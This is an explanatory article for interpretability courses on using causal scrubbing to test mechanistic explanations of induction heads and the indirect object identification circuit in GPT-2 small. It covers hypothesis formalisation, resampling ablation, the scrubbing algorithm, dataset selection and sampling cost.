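# Using causal scrubbing to test induction and indirect object identification explanations in interpretability courses

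## Background: two small circuits and what it means to explain them

Causal scrubbing tests explanations of how a neural network does something. Any such explanation identifies some of the network's internal signals as the ones that matter, which implies that changing the others should not hurt performance much. To run the test, a researcher replaces all those other signals at once with signals recorded on other inputs, then measures how much of the network's performance remains. The method comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts published in December 2022 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

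Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. Students commonly meet two of the field's findings early on: the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text, and the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which picks the right name to finish a sentence about one person giving something to another. Both have explanations that fit in a few lines, but we need some vocabulary to ask precisely whether the network really works that way.

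### Tokens, logits and loss

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several, so "Dursley" with a space before it becomes " D", "urs" and "ley". After each token, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

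Loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that comes next, so lower is better. The loss is 0 when the model gives that token a probability of 100%, about 0.69 at 50%, and about 4.6 at 1%.

Work on IOI uses a narrower measure, the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the logits of any other tokens. A logit difference of 3.56 means the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, though both names could still be unlikely.

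### The residual stream and attention heads

Both circuits are parts of transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token position, which starts as an embedding (a learned vector standing for the token). Each component reads from this vector and adds its output back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

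The components come in two kinds. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are small feed-forward networks that work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, and each head does so in four steps:

1. At every position it multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value.
2. At the current position it takes the dot product of the query with the key of each position so far, the current one included. A high product means a good match.
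3. Softmax turns these products into weights that add up to one, the head's attention pattern. A head "attends to" the positions with large weights.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

Queries and keys determine where an attention head gets information from, and values determine what information it carries over. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. They also show that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs are added together, although programmers usually write the computation in a form that hides this.

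We can talk about parts of a model only because their outputs are added together. In a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs, each second-layer head reads a sum of nine terms (the embedding and the outputs of the eight first-layer heads), leaving aside normalisation and positional information. Any of the nine might matter for the head's query, key or value, so there are 27 possible routes into that head, even without distinguishing between token positions. A mechanistic explanation has to specify which of these routes matter.

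In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In an older usage, the nodes are meaningful directions in the model's internal space, which are finer-grained than components. A path is a route that information takes through several nodes. Since a single head usually lies on many paths, a claim about which heads matter is weaker than a claim about which paths matter.

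### The induction story

Suppose a text has mentioned Mr. Dursley and has now reached "Mrs. Durs". The last token is "urs", and a good prediction for the next is "ley". The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* in Redwood's series covers this example and gives the standard account of how a two-layer model predicts "ley".

First, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from the earlier "ley" to the "urs" just before it and copies information about "urs" into the residual stream at "ley". In the second layer, the induction head at the latest "urs" forms its query from that token, and its key at the earlier "ley" comes from the copied information. The query and key match, so the head attends to the earlier "ley". It then copies the identity of that token, which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

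The second head's keys represent each position by the token before it, so a query for "urs" matches the token that followed "urs" last time. This requires two layers because the second head needs the first one's output. The explanation uses three of the 27 candidate routes: the embedding into the query, the embedding into the value, and the previous-token head into the key.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning here means the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. Their evidence is causal for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. They needed a way to identify induction heads in many models without tracing mechanisms, so they defined them by behaviour. On a repeated sequence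 of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes that token more likely to be predicted. Random tokens suit this test because knowing which words usually follow which does not help predict them.

But a head can pass that test without working the way the explanation describes. The definition doesn't specify whether the query depends only on the current token or also on the two or three before it, or whether other first-layer heads contribute to the keys. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that some models match further back than one token. The claim that a head does induction is different from the claim that it does so by these three routes, and only the second explains the mechanism.

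### The IOI story

In IOI the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does this. The model, which OpenAI released, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and 124 million parameters, according to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026). A three-step algorithm is enough for the task:

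1. Find the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Drop the name that occurs twice: John.
3. Output the name that remains: Mary.

The paper matches each step with a class of heads. Duplicate Token Heads are active at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for the subject, John) are active at the final token and use that signal to change the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to both occurrences of "John". The Name Mover Heads copy the names they attend to, so they mostly copy "Mary".

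The full circuit is more complicated, with 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the other four classes, previous-token heads and induction heads, also appear in the induction circuit, and here they help detect the repeated name. In this circuit, though, the induction heads' output signals to later heads that the name has occurred before and where, and the paper leaves open how that works. The remaining two classes are heads that lower the correct name's score and backup heads that take over when the Name Mover Heads are missing.

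Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%. The circuit is therefore an account of how the model ranks two names, but not a full account of how it finishes the sentence. Lawrence Chan, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, complained in a review under Redwood Research's companion post to the paper that early versions had not clearly distinguished the two.

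Under the three-step explanation, the model relies on spotting the duplicated name, so repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so extra text alone was not the cause. This is decent evidence for step two but weak evidence for the 26 heads because, as Wang and colleagues concede, someone who didn't know the circuit could have found the same trick with enough effort.

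The example is still useful as a test case. *The price of knowing how a network computes* uses the task on GPT-2 small and on five retrained versions of it, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) takes the published groups of heads as its reference circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces a method for finding circuits and tries to recover circuits from earlier work, including the one for IOI.

### From ablation to causal scrubbing

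Before causal scrubbing, researchers mostly checked a circuit by ablation, which means disabling part of the model and observing how the behaviour changes. Three common methods do this by replacing a component's activation, the value it produces on a given input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with the same component's activation on another, randomly chosen input.

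The IOI project ran into trouble with these checks. In an early version, the team mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, using averages over IOI sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average lost information about which name was repeated but still indicated that one was, which helps with the task. Ablating the heads that detect repetition therefore seemed to do little, and the team could easily have concluded that those heads were unimportant. They switched to averages over sentences with three different names, so that no name repeated.

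Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying. A small drop after an ablation can therefore mean either that a component does nothing or that other components can do its job.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the published posts, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argued that each interpretability project designed its own ablations by hand, and that these usually tested which components mattered but not what information each one handled. They wanted a procedure that derives the interventions mechanically from a precisely written explanation. They chose resampling ablation and credited the IOI work as a strong inspiration. They also invited readers to try the method in person at REMIX,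 Redwood's interpretability programme, so the method was linked to teaching before its public release.

Redwood then used causal scrubbing to test both explanations. In a two-layer attention-only model, the textbook explanation of induction recovered 35% of the gap in loss between the model with its induction heads fed unrelated text and the intact model. The IOI test on GPT-2 small used a different measure, logit difference. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, found that the published circuit kept 50% of the original logit difference, or 22% under a stricter interpretation of which paths the circuit allows.

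## Writing a mechanism as a hypothesis that can fail

A score of 35% or 22% means little without the exact claim being tested. Students usually explain induction in one sentence, saying that one head looks back a token and a second head finds the match and copies what came next. Nobody can test this explanation until it specifies which changes inside the network should be harmless. Writing a hypothesis for causal scrubbing mostly means specifying those changes before running any experiments.

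### A hypothesis in three parts

A student first has to define the behaviour as a number, which in causal scrubbing is the average of some quantity over a dataset. Each item in the dataset contains a prompt and the right answer, so the quantity can be the model's loss on that answer. To study exact induction, for example, a student could collect prompts of the form "... A B ... A", with B as the expected next token, and average the model's loss on B.

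Redwood Research then defines a hypothesis as three things, written (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of the model. Its nodes are computations, and its arrows show which results feed into which. It includes the calculation of the loss, and it must give the same result as the original on every possible input.
- I is the interpretation, a second and usually much simpler graph. Its nodes compute things a person can name, such as "which name occurs twice".
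- c is a mapping from I into G. For each node of I, it picks out the node of G that supposedly does that job.

Redwood's toy example is a model with four internal nodes, whose input includes three numbers. Nodes A, B and C each read the input, and D combines their results. A researcher believes that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D is true if either check succeeds. The interpretation graph has a node for each of these three computations, and c maps them to A, B and D. No node maps to C, and the interpretation doesn't use the third number.

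The mapping only pairs up nodes and doesn't specify how to read a feature off an activation, so the test checks something weaker than "A represents this feature". It checks whether A's activations on two inputs are interchangeable when the inputs agree on the feature. Suppose the hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is above 3. The numbers 5 and 8 both are, so under the hypothesis we can swap A's activations between an input that starts with 5 and one that starts with 8. If A actually computes whether the first number is above 5, and the second number is 0, the model's answer is false for 5 and true for 8, so the swap flips the answer and the hypothesis fails. But the test can't distinguish "A is true when the number is above 3" from "A is true when the number is 3 or less", because both sort the inputs into the same two groups.

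The interpretation can be a rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer. The hypothesis then implies that the model is wrong in the same cases. The three-step account of IOI is one such rule, since it fails when both names occur twice.

Redwood requires c to match input to input and output to output, and sets two further conditions. First, no two nodes of I may share a node of G. Each activation therefore stands for one thing, and if a component does two jobs, the researcher first has to split it into two nodes of G. Second, wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have an arrow between their counterparts. This rules out flows of information that the network's connections don't allow, such as a first-layer head using the output of a second-layer head. When both conditions hold, G contains an exact copy of I, made up of complete paths from input to output.

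But c doesn't have to cover all of G, and most of a hypothesis's risk of failing comes from the parts it leaves out. Leaving a node or arrow of G without a counterpart in I amounts to claiming that it is unimportant. If an unmapped part carries information that the behaviour needs, the explanation is incomplete. The test checks for this by replacing the unmapped parts with activations from other inputs. Forgetting a component can therefore lower the score as much as getting one wrong, whereas an ordinary written explanation has no penalty for omissions.

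A hypothesis also specifies which arrows matter, so a component can matter on one path and not on another. Chan and colleagues draw an early induction hypothesis in which I matches G except that it has no arrow from the first attention layer to the induction heads' values. In this hypothesis, the first layer still matters for the heads' keys and queries.

A component is "unimportant" here if it carries no relevant information about the particular input, though it may still affect the behaviour. For example, if a head adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text, a hypothesis can safely leave it out, even though deleting the head might ruin the model.

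Researchers outside Redwood also match simple causal graphs to networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when an intelligible algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network, and that theory includes causal scrubbing.

### Rewriting the model so that a claim can name part of it

The graph G doesn't have to follow the layout in the model's code. Any graph that computes the same function is allowed, and Redwood's researchers often rearrange the model before they write a claim about it.

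The simplest way to rearrange the model's graph is to split a sum. The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can, for example, give three heads their own nodes and group the remaining terms into a fourth. Chan and colleagues list other rearrangements. A researcher can duplicate a node when later components use its output for different purposes, or merge several nodes that together compute one feature. If a feature supposedly occupies only some directions of an activation, the researcher can write the activation as the sum of the part along those directions and the rest.

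A more ambitious claim describes what a component computes. Suppose a student thinks that some simple function f predicts the output of an MLP. The student can split the MLP's output in two with an identity that comes up in the discussion under Redwood's post:

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

An activation equals f(x), the student's prediction of it, plus the error of that prediction. This holds for any f, so the rewritten graph still computes exactly what the model computes. The hypothesis is that only f(x) matters, so the test takes the error from a different input.

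If the MLP outputs 3.2 on an input where f predicts 3.0, and the error on the other input is −0.1, the scrubbed model uses 2.9 in place of 3.2. If the errors are all small noise like this, the behaviour should survive. If f is badly wrong, the errors contain information the model uses, and swapping them damages the behaviour. When f is always zero, the whole output counts as error, so the student is in effect claiming that the MLP doesn't matter. When f is the MLP itself, the error is always zero, so the claim can't fail but explains nothing.

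Redwood used this kind of rewrite on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One first-layer head seemed to compute the proportion of parentheses that are open. Redwood wrote a function to predict the head's output from that proportion, and claimed that the difference between the actual and predicted outputs was unimportant. A rewrite can also use a product instead of a sum, with a node for each factor, though Redwood had not needed this in practice at the time a reader asked about it.

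Chan and colleagues call the freedom to rewrite G "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". One difficulty is that a giant table listing the model's output for every input computes the same function, but we would learn nothing about the network's mechanism from a claim about the table. Causal scrubbing does not rule out such a graph, so a person has to judge whether G still describes the network. In a class, it seems sensible to ask students to show the algebra and to keep every node recognisable as a component of the real model or a part of one.

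### The induction story as three claims

Redwood's naive induction hypothesis concerns a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. By looking at attention patterns, the researchers picked out two second-layer heads as likely induction heads and one first-layer head as the previous-token head. They then rewrote the model so that they could feed the induction heads' values, queries and keys separately. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* makes three claims about these inputs, which we can word as follows:

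1. The induction heads' values come only from the token embeddings, with no dependence on the first attention layer.
2. Their queries also come only from the token embeddings.
3. Their keys come only from the previous-token head, and specifically from what that head picks up at the previous token.

In the formal version, I is G without the arrows that supposedly don't matter, and every node of I passes on its input unchanged. So the claims are about where information comes from, not what the heads do with it. The parts of the story that students remember best, "finds the match" and "copies what came next", are not in the hypothesis. Claim 1 could still be true if an induction head used the embedding of "ley" to predict a different token.

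In the Dursley example, claim 1 covers the value at the earlier "ley". It is more specific than the usual explanation that the head copies the token, because by the second layer there are two versions of the token to copy. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current position, which changes the token's representation there in a predictable way. The induction head may have learned to read this changed version, a possibility that claim 1 rules out and the usual explanation leaves open.

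Claim 2 means that the query at the second "urs" can depend on "urs" but not on anything before it. The usual explanation, that the head looks for an earlier occurrence of "the same thing", doesn't specify how much must match. Here " D" and "urs" both match, and a head that used both tokens could attend more strongly than one that used "urs" alone. A student who thinks longer matches should count for more therefore disagrees with claim 2.

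Claim 3 needs the most care. It excludes the embedding at the position itself, so the key at the earlier "ley" can reflect "urs" but not "ley". The claim would be false if the head did induction more readily for some continuations than for others. Claim 3 also excludes the other seven first-layer heads.

For claim 3, cutting off every other input to the keys would have shown whether the induction heads rely on this particular first-layer head, but not whether it works as a previous-token head. It sometimes attends to the current token or to the marker at the start of the text. Redwood therefore added two sub-claims, that the way the head's attention varies from text to text is unimportant and that only what it reads at the previous position matters. To express them, the researchers took the attention weights from an unrelated text and split the head's output into what comes from the previous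 position and what comes from everywhere else. Only the information read at the previous position still came from the real text. A student can confirm that the head usually attends to the previous token by glancing at an attention pattern, but Redwood's stronger version implies that the exceptions make no difference.

The rest of the model, including the other six second-layer heads, receives the real text throughout, so the hypothesis is only about how the two induction heads contribute, not about how the model predicts text in general.

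For IOI, a student will probably want to make claims about features as well as paths, and loose wording can make those claims ambiguous. For example, "the S-Inhibition Heads signal which name is repeated" could mean that the heads' output represents the name itself. In that case, we should be able to swap the output between any two sentences that repeat "John", wherever "John" appears. Or it could mean that the output represents the position of the repeated name, so that we can swap it between sentences with the repetition in the same place, whatever the name is. The two readings permit different replacements, so one can fail while the other passes.

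### Two definitions of an induction head

Careful wording doesn't help if "induction head" changes meaning halfway through a hypothesis. Alexandre Variengien points out in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that the term has two definitions in the literature.

Elhage and colleagues define induction mechanistically, as a behaviour in two-layer attention-only models together with a minimal set of paths that produces it. Olsson and colleagues define it behaviourally, using a test on repeated random tokens that scores each head on prefix matching (attending to the right token) and copying (raising that token's logit compared with the others).

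A head with the textbook mechanism also meets the behavioural definition, but a head can meet that definition without using the mechanism. In a model with positional embeddings, for instance, a head could compute the position of the earlier copy of the current token and attend to the position after it.

Random tokens also remove most of what a head might respond to in real text. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated things with natural language and fall back on induction when nothing else is useful. The IOI circuit offers some support, since two of its Name Mover Heads and two of its induction heads are in the top 10% on both scores. The scores don't separate these two classes, even though they have different jobs in the circuit. The scores also miss some heads. In a discussion under the post, Variengien mentions heads in GPT-2 small that depend on distant context but score low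 as induction heads.

According to Variengien, many texts introduce induction heads as the two-layer circuit and then add that these heads may account for most in-context learning. But researchers identified the heads in the second claim by their behaviour, so the evidence for that claim doesn't carry over to the circuit.

A student can protect a claim from any result by shifting what it means. Suppose the claim is that head 5.5 of GPT-2 small "is an induction head". High scores on random tokens seem to confirm it. If causal scrubbing then gives the three-path explanation a low score, the student can reply that the head still attends to the right token, so it's still an induction head. The fix is to split the claim into two that can fail independently. "On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 puts most of its attention on the token that followed the current token last time" is false if the attention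 goes elsewhere. "Its keys come only from a previous-token head" is doubtful if replacing the keys' other inputs hurts the model's performance.

Variengien thinks the textbook mechanism is probably the best short description of the heads in the two-layer model. If you could choose only one path each for the keys, queries and values, the textbook three would likely be the best choice. But many other paths could still matter, which the naive hypothesis rules out.

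### Why more specific claims usually score lower

Each detail that a student adds to a hypothesis lets the test replace more of the model's activations. The hypothesis that everything in the model matters permits no replacements, so it scores 100% without explaining how the model works.

A comment under *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* uses sorting algorithms as an example. An interpretation graph with a single node, "sort the list", predicts very little, so the test can't tell whether the model uses quicksort or mergesort, which both produce the same sorted list. If the graph breaks quicksort into several nodes, the hypothesis also predicts intermediate results, and it would fail on a model that used mergesort. The commenter recommends thinking of causal scrubbing as a way to compute a prediction from the hypothesis.

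In Redwood's work on parentheses, the score fell as the hypothesis became more specific. The broadest claim named three heads and what each one checks, for instance whether the string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. It recovered 93% of the loss, on a scale where 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. Adding a claim about where two of the heads get their information lowered the score to 88%. Adding only a claim about the third head's input to the broadest claim lowered it to 84%. With all of the claims together, the score was 72%. That version combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run, 42 of them going into one head with a separate input for each position in the string, so every small inaccuracy had many more chances to lower the score.

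The 72% hypothesis makes the same broad claim as the 93% one and adds more specific claims. Its lower score shows that these additions are imperfect, not that it is a worse account. A more specific hypothesis can also score higher, because replacements occasionally remove interference that was hurting the model. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the test could replace under the hypothesis.

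### A template

Students should predict the score before the run, because adding detail to a hypothesis tends to lower its score and almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards. Redwood's researchers described the naive induction test to some of the people behind *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, who guessed the score roughly right. This suggests that people who knew the mechanism well already thought the simple version left out a great deal.

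The dataset deserves as much thought as the mechanism, because it determines which behaviour the hypothesis has to explain. Chan and colleagues at Redwood note that induction heads also seem to do "soft" induction, in which seeing A followed by B makes words like B more likely after words like A. A dataset of exact repeats would exclude this. They used web text and kept prompts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. They didn't check whether it helped in each prompt, because they also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use induction.

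The template below has the naive induction hypothesis filled in. The predicted score is only an illustration.

| Field | What to write | Naive induction hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the model does, in one sentence | Two second-layer heads lower the model's loss where earlier text is a guide to the next token |
| Dataset | The inputs and the rule for choosing them | Web text, keeping prompts whose last token is one after which induction tends to help |
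| Metric | The number, and what 0% and 100% stand for | Loss on the actual next token. 0%: the induction heads run on unrelated text. 100%: the intact model |
| What matters | Each path or component, and the information it carries | Token embeddings into the values and queries; the previous token, through the previous-token head, into the keys |
| What does not matter | Everything the test may replace, starting with the omissions a reader is most likely to dispute | All other inputs to the induction heads, including earlier tokens in the query and the current token in the key |
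| Predicted score | A number fixed before the run, and the result that would count as failure | "80% of the loss recovered; below 60%, the three claims together leave out something important" |

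## Running the test by resampling activations

Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist", meaning the test may make any swap the hypothesis doesn't rule out. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can in the same run.

### Allowed and forbidden swaps in the toy model

In Redwood's toy model, node A supposedly tests whether the first of three numbers is above 3, node B tests whether the second is, and D is true if either test succeeds. Node C and the third number are unimportant. Each item in the dataset has a label, and the behaviour to explain is the model's loss on that label.

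Suppose the model is running on (5, 6, 7) and we want to substitute activations from (8, 0, 4). Both inputs have the label "true".

| Node | Value on (5, 6, 7) | Value on (8, 0, 4) | Can we swap in the activation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first number above 3 | true | true | Yes |
| B: second number above 3 | true | false | No |
| D: A or B | true | true | Yes |
| C | unimportant | unimportant | Yes, from this or any other input |

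The forbidden swap at B would not change the answer here, because A is enough to make D true. But on (2, 6, 7) the same swap would change the answer from true to false. The hypothesis only implies that a swap is safe when B gives the same result on both inputs.

The swaps at A and D replace an activation with an equivalent one from an input that agrees on the relevant feature. The swap at C replaces an unimportant activation, so the replacement can come from any input. Values passed along unimportant arrows can also come from any input. For example, the second number matters for B but supposedly not for A, so A's second number can come from any input, but B's can't.

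### Why each path needs its own copy of the input

In an ordinary run, A, B and C all receive the same three numbers, so we can't change the second number for A without also changing it for B. Redwood solves this by "treeifying" the model, which means giving every path from input to output its own copy of the input. The toy model has nine such paths, because each of the three numbers goes to three nodes. In the treeified model, replacing an activation is the same as replacing every copy of the input upstream of it.

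The previous-token head's output at the earlier "ley" feeds into both the key and the value of the induction head. Under the naive induction hypothesis, that output matters only for the key. To test this hypothesis too, we have to run the previous-token head on the real text for the key and on a different text for the value.

### The algorithm, from output to input

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards one path at a time, choosing inputs as it goes, so the researcher doesn't have to build the whole tree. In the pseudocode below, `I` is the interpretation graph, `G` is the model's graph and `c` maps the nodes of `I` to nodes of `G`.

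```
def scrub(node, ref):            # node is in I; ref is the example to match
    part = c[node]               # the corresponding node of G
    if part is the input:
        return ref

    filler = random example      # shared by all unimportant parents of part
    inputs = {}
    for p in parents of part:
        if p == c[q] for some parent q of node:        # important
            match = random example where q has the same value as on ref
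            inputs[p] = scrub(q, match)
        else:                                          # unimportant
            inputs[p] = activation of p on filler
    return part, computed from inputs

score = average of scrub(output of I, random example) over many draws
```

Here is one run of the toy model by hand. The first two inputs are Redwood's and the rest are made up.

1. Draw (5, 6, 7) as the reference. Its label, "true", is the one we will use to compute the loss.
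2. D matters to the output, so draw an input that agrees with the reference on D. One possibility is (8, 0, 4).
3. Now choose inputs for D's three parents. A must agree with (8, 0, 4) that the first number is above 3, so (9, 1, 2) will do. B must agree that the second number is not above 3, so (2, 3, 8) will do. C can have anything, such as (1, 7, 5).
4. Only the first number matters to A, so A keeps the 9 and takes its other two numbers from a random input, (4, 8, 6). It therefore runs on (9, 8, 6). B keeps the 3, takes the rest from (7, 2, 1) and runs on (7, 3, 1).
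5. D combines the three activations. If the hypothesis is right, A is true and B is false, so D is true and matches the label.

The model never reads the numbers 5, 6 and 7. The reference only supplies the label and limits which inputs we can draw in step 2.

In step 3, A and B must match the same input, (8, 0, 4), even though they get their activations from different inputs. The earlier draft by Chan and colleagues describes this correctly in prose, but its pseudocode is wrong. For each parent of D, the pseudocode draws an input that agrees on D, without requiring it to agree on the parent. A could then get its activation from (1, 6, 2) and B from (8, 0, 4), since D is true on both. But A is false on (1, 6, 2) and B is false on (8, 0, 4), so D comes out false and a correct hypothesis loses performance. Students should use the published version.

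The draft also defines precisely what it means to make as many replacements as possible. Each node of the interpretation must receive each combination of values as often as it would on ordinary data. For example, if A and B are both true on 36% of the dataset, D must receive that combination in 36% of runs. Within that constraint, the algorithm chooses the copies of the input as randomly as possible by sampling from the maximum-entropy distribution.

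In step 4, A took its second and third numbers from the same random input. Redwood uses one random input for all the unimportant parents of a node because otherwise the score would depend on how the researcher divided the model into nodes. For example, an attention layer could be one node or eight, one for each head. With separate random inputs, the eight-node graph would mix activations from eight texts while the one-node graph would use a single text, even though both graphs describe the same model and make the same claim. Using separate inputs is also valid, but it tests a more specific hypothesis, that the relationships between the unimportant parts don't matter either.

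Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later concluded in a comment on Redwood Research's post that something simpler probably wouldn't have worked. The aim was to get one number for a whole explanation, and Shlegeris didn't see how to do that without making every intervention at once.

### Why use activations from other inputs

Redwood bases its case for resampling on what researchers mean when they say a component doesn't matter. They mean only that its output carries no relevant information about the particular input. They can't mean that nothing uses the output, because then we could replace it with huge numbers or NaN ("not a number"), which would wreck almost any real model. Substituting the component's activation from a random input tests the claim directly, because that activation looks like the component's usual output but has no connection to the right answer.

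Zero and mean ablation test whether the model would still work if the component always produced the same value. Redwood Research gives three reasons to avoid them:

- They can give the model values it has never encountered. Suppose a component's activations form a ring when we plot them in two dimensions. Their mean lies in the empty middle, and training gave the later layers no reason to handle such a value sensibly.
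- They can change measured performance in unpredictable ways. Imagine a model that predicts a quantity and happens to give higher answers when some irrelevant component is stuck at its mean. On data where the model already guesses too high, mean ablation makes the component look useful. On data where it guesses too low, the same ablation makes the component look harmful.
- They remove variation that the model may depend on. Suppose training has taught a model to use a backup whenever one component outputs zero. Zero ablation triggers the backup and performance hardly drops, so the component looks irrelevant. Resampling gives the model a plausible but wrong value, the backup stays off and performance falls.

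The backup heads in the IOI circuit suggest that the third problem is plausible. Adding random noise to activations, as the older method of causal tracing does, also gives the model unfamiliar values. The noise may have no effect if the activations are much larger.

The argument is convincing for a single component, but less so when a test combines activations from dozens of inputs, because the combination may be unrealistic even if each activation is realistic. In the run above, A read (9, 8, 6), which might not occur anywhere in the dataset. In a language model, a query from one text might be compared with keys from another. Resampling therefore reduces the chance of putting the model in a situation it wasn't trained to handle, but doesn't eliminate it.

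### The version with two texts

Redwood could test induction without the full algorithm. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the researchers paired each example with one other sequence from the dataset. Paths that matter under the hypothesis receive the original text, and scrubbed paths receive the other sequence. The researchers call the embeddings of the two texts `emb` and `emb2`, respectively.

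For the naive hypothesis, the inputs to the two induction heads look roughly like this:

```
value input = embedding(real)  + layer 1 output(other)
query input = embedding(real)  + layer 1 output(other)
key input   = embedding(other) + previous-token head(real)
                               + seven other heads(other)
```

This leaves out the normalisation step and the two sub-claims about the previous-token head. To test one claim alone, we scrub only the input it concerns and compute the other two inputs entirely from the real text.

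Two texts are enough to test the naive hypothesis because every node in its interpretation passes on its input unchanged, so different examples generally give a node different values. The test therefore has no equivalent activations to swap in and only has to replace the unimportant inputs.

The shortcut still differs from the full algorithm, which draws separate random texts for the query, key and value. The shortcut uses the same text for all three, so the replaced parts keep the relationships they would have in ordinary text. This makes the test somewhat less demanding.

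A student testing a claim about a feature, such as the position of the repeated name in IOI, can't resample activations from just any input, because the input has to match the original on that feature.

### Choosing the data

The dataset supplies both the examples that we score and the replacement activations. If every item has some property, resampling can't remove the information that the property is present. For example, an activation from any IOI sentence still indicates that some name occurs twice. For this reason, the IOI team chose to average activations over sentences in which no name repeats.

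For induction, Redwood used validation data from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in sequences of 300 tokens. To choose the tokens after which induction tends to help, the researchers compared two simple predictors. The bigram predictor estimates how likely token B is to follow token A from how often it does so in general. The induction predictor starts from the same estimate and adjusts it using the current text:

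log-odds of B after A = bigram log-odds + β(m − n)

Here m is how many times B has followed A earlier in the text, n is how many times something else has, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, suppose B follows A 1% of the time in general but has followed it both times A appeared earlier in this text. With β = 2, the induction predictor gives B a probability of about 36%. A token A went on the list if the induction predictor's average loss after it was lower than the bigram predictor's by at least a small threshold.

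The researchers guessed that other ways of choosing the tokens would give similar results. But Redwood's hypotheses recovered less of the loss when the researchers scored them on all tokens instead of a filtered set, so a student who skips the filter shouldn't expect to reproduce the published numbers.

Matching can fail when a feature is rare. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one such text exists on the web, so it can only be matched with itself. The algorithm then replaces the activation with an identical one, and the claim passes without a real test. Features with continuous values have the same problem, because causal scrubbing requires an exact match.

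It therefore makes sense to count how many matches each example has before running the test. Matches are easy to get for IOI because students can generate as many sentences as they need from templates.

### How many samples, and at what cost

The score is an average over random draws, so it has sampling error. In the parentheses experiments, Redwood used 2,000 scrubbed inputs for each hypothesis, drawn from 100,000 strings, and the standard errors were around one or two percentage points of loss recovered. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so using 500 samples would roughly double it. With 500, you could probably tell a score of 35% from 60%, but not 86% from 89%.

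In its induction experiments, Redwood gave each example the same partner every time, which made comparisons between hypotheses more precise. An unusually damaging partner lowered the scores of all the hypotheses, so its effect mostly cancelled out in the comparisons. Fixed pairings don't make any single score more accurate. Repeating all the experiments with new partners would show how much the scores depend on the pairing.

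The full algorithm can be slow because it visits an important node once for every path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. An interpretation with 3 layers of 8 nodes, where every node feeds into all the nodes of the next layer, has 8³ = 512 paths. With 12 layers, it has about 69 billion. A Redwood researcher confirmed the problem in the post's comments and mentioned several efforts to fix it.

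The size of the model affects the amount of computation much less. An unimportant parent requires only one ordinary run on one input, however many layers come before it, so testing a hypothesis with five nodes can take little computation even on a large network. The version with two texts takes about as much computation as running the model twice.

### Available code

Redwood eventually released its code, along with teaching material from REMIX. But a Redwood researcher had advised people to write their own implementation, because Redwood's software was probably not worth the trouble of using. One reader wrote a version over a weekend, and it worked on the one example they tried. Shlegeris later described the method as "moderately annoying to implement" and thought this was one reason few people had built on it.

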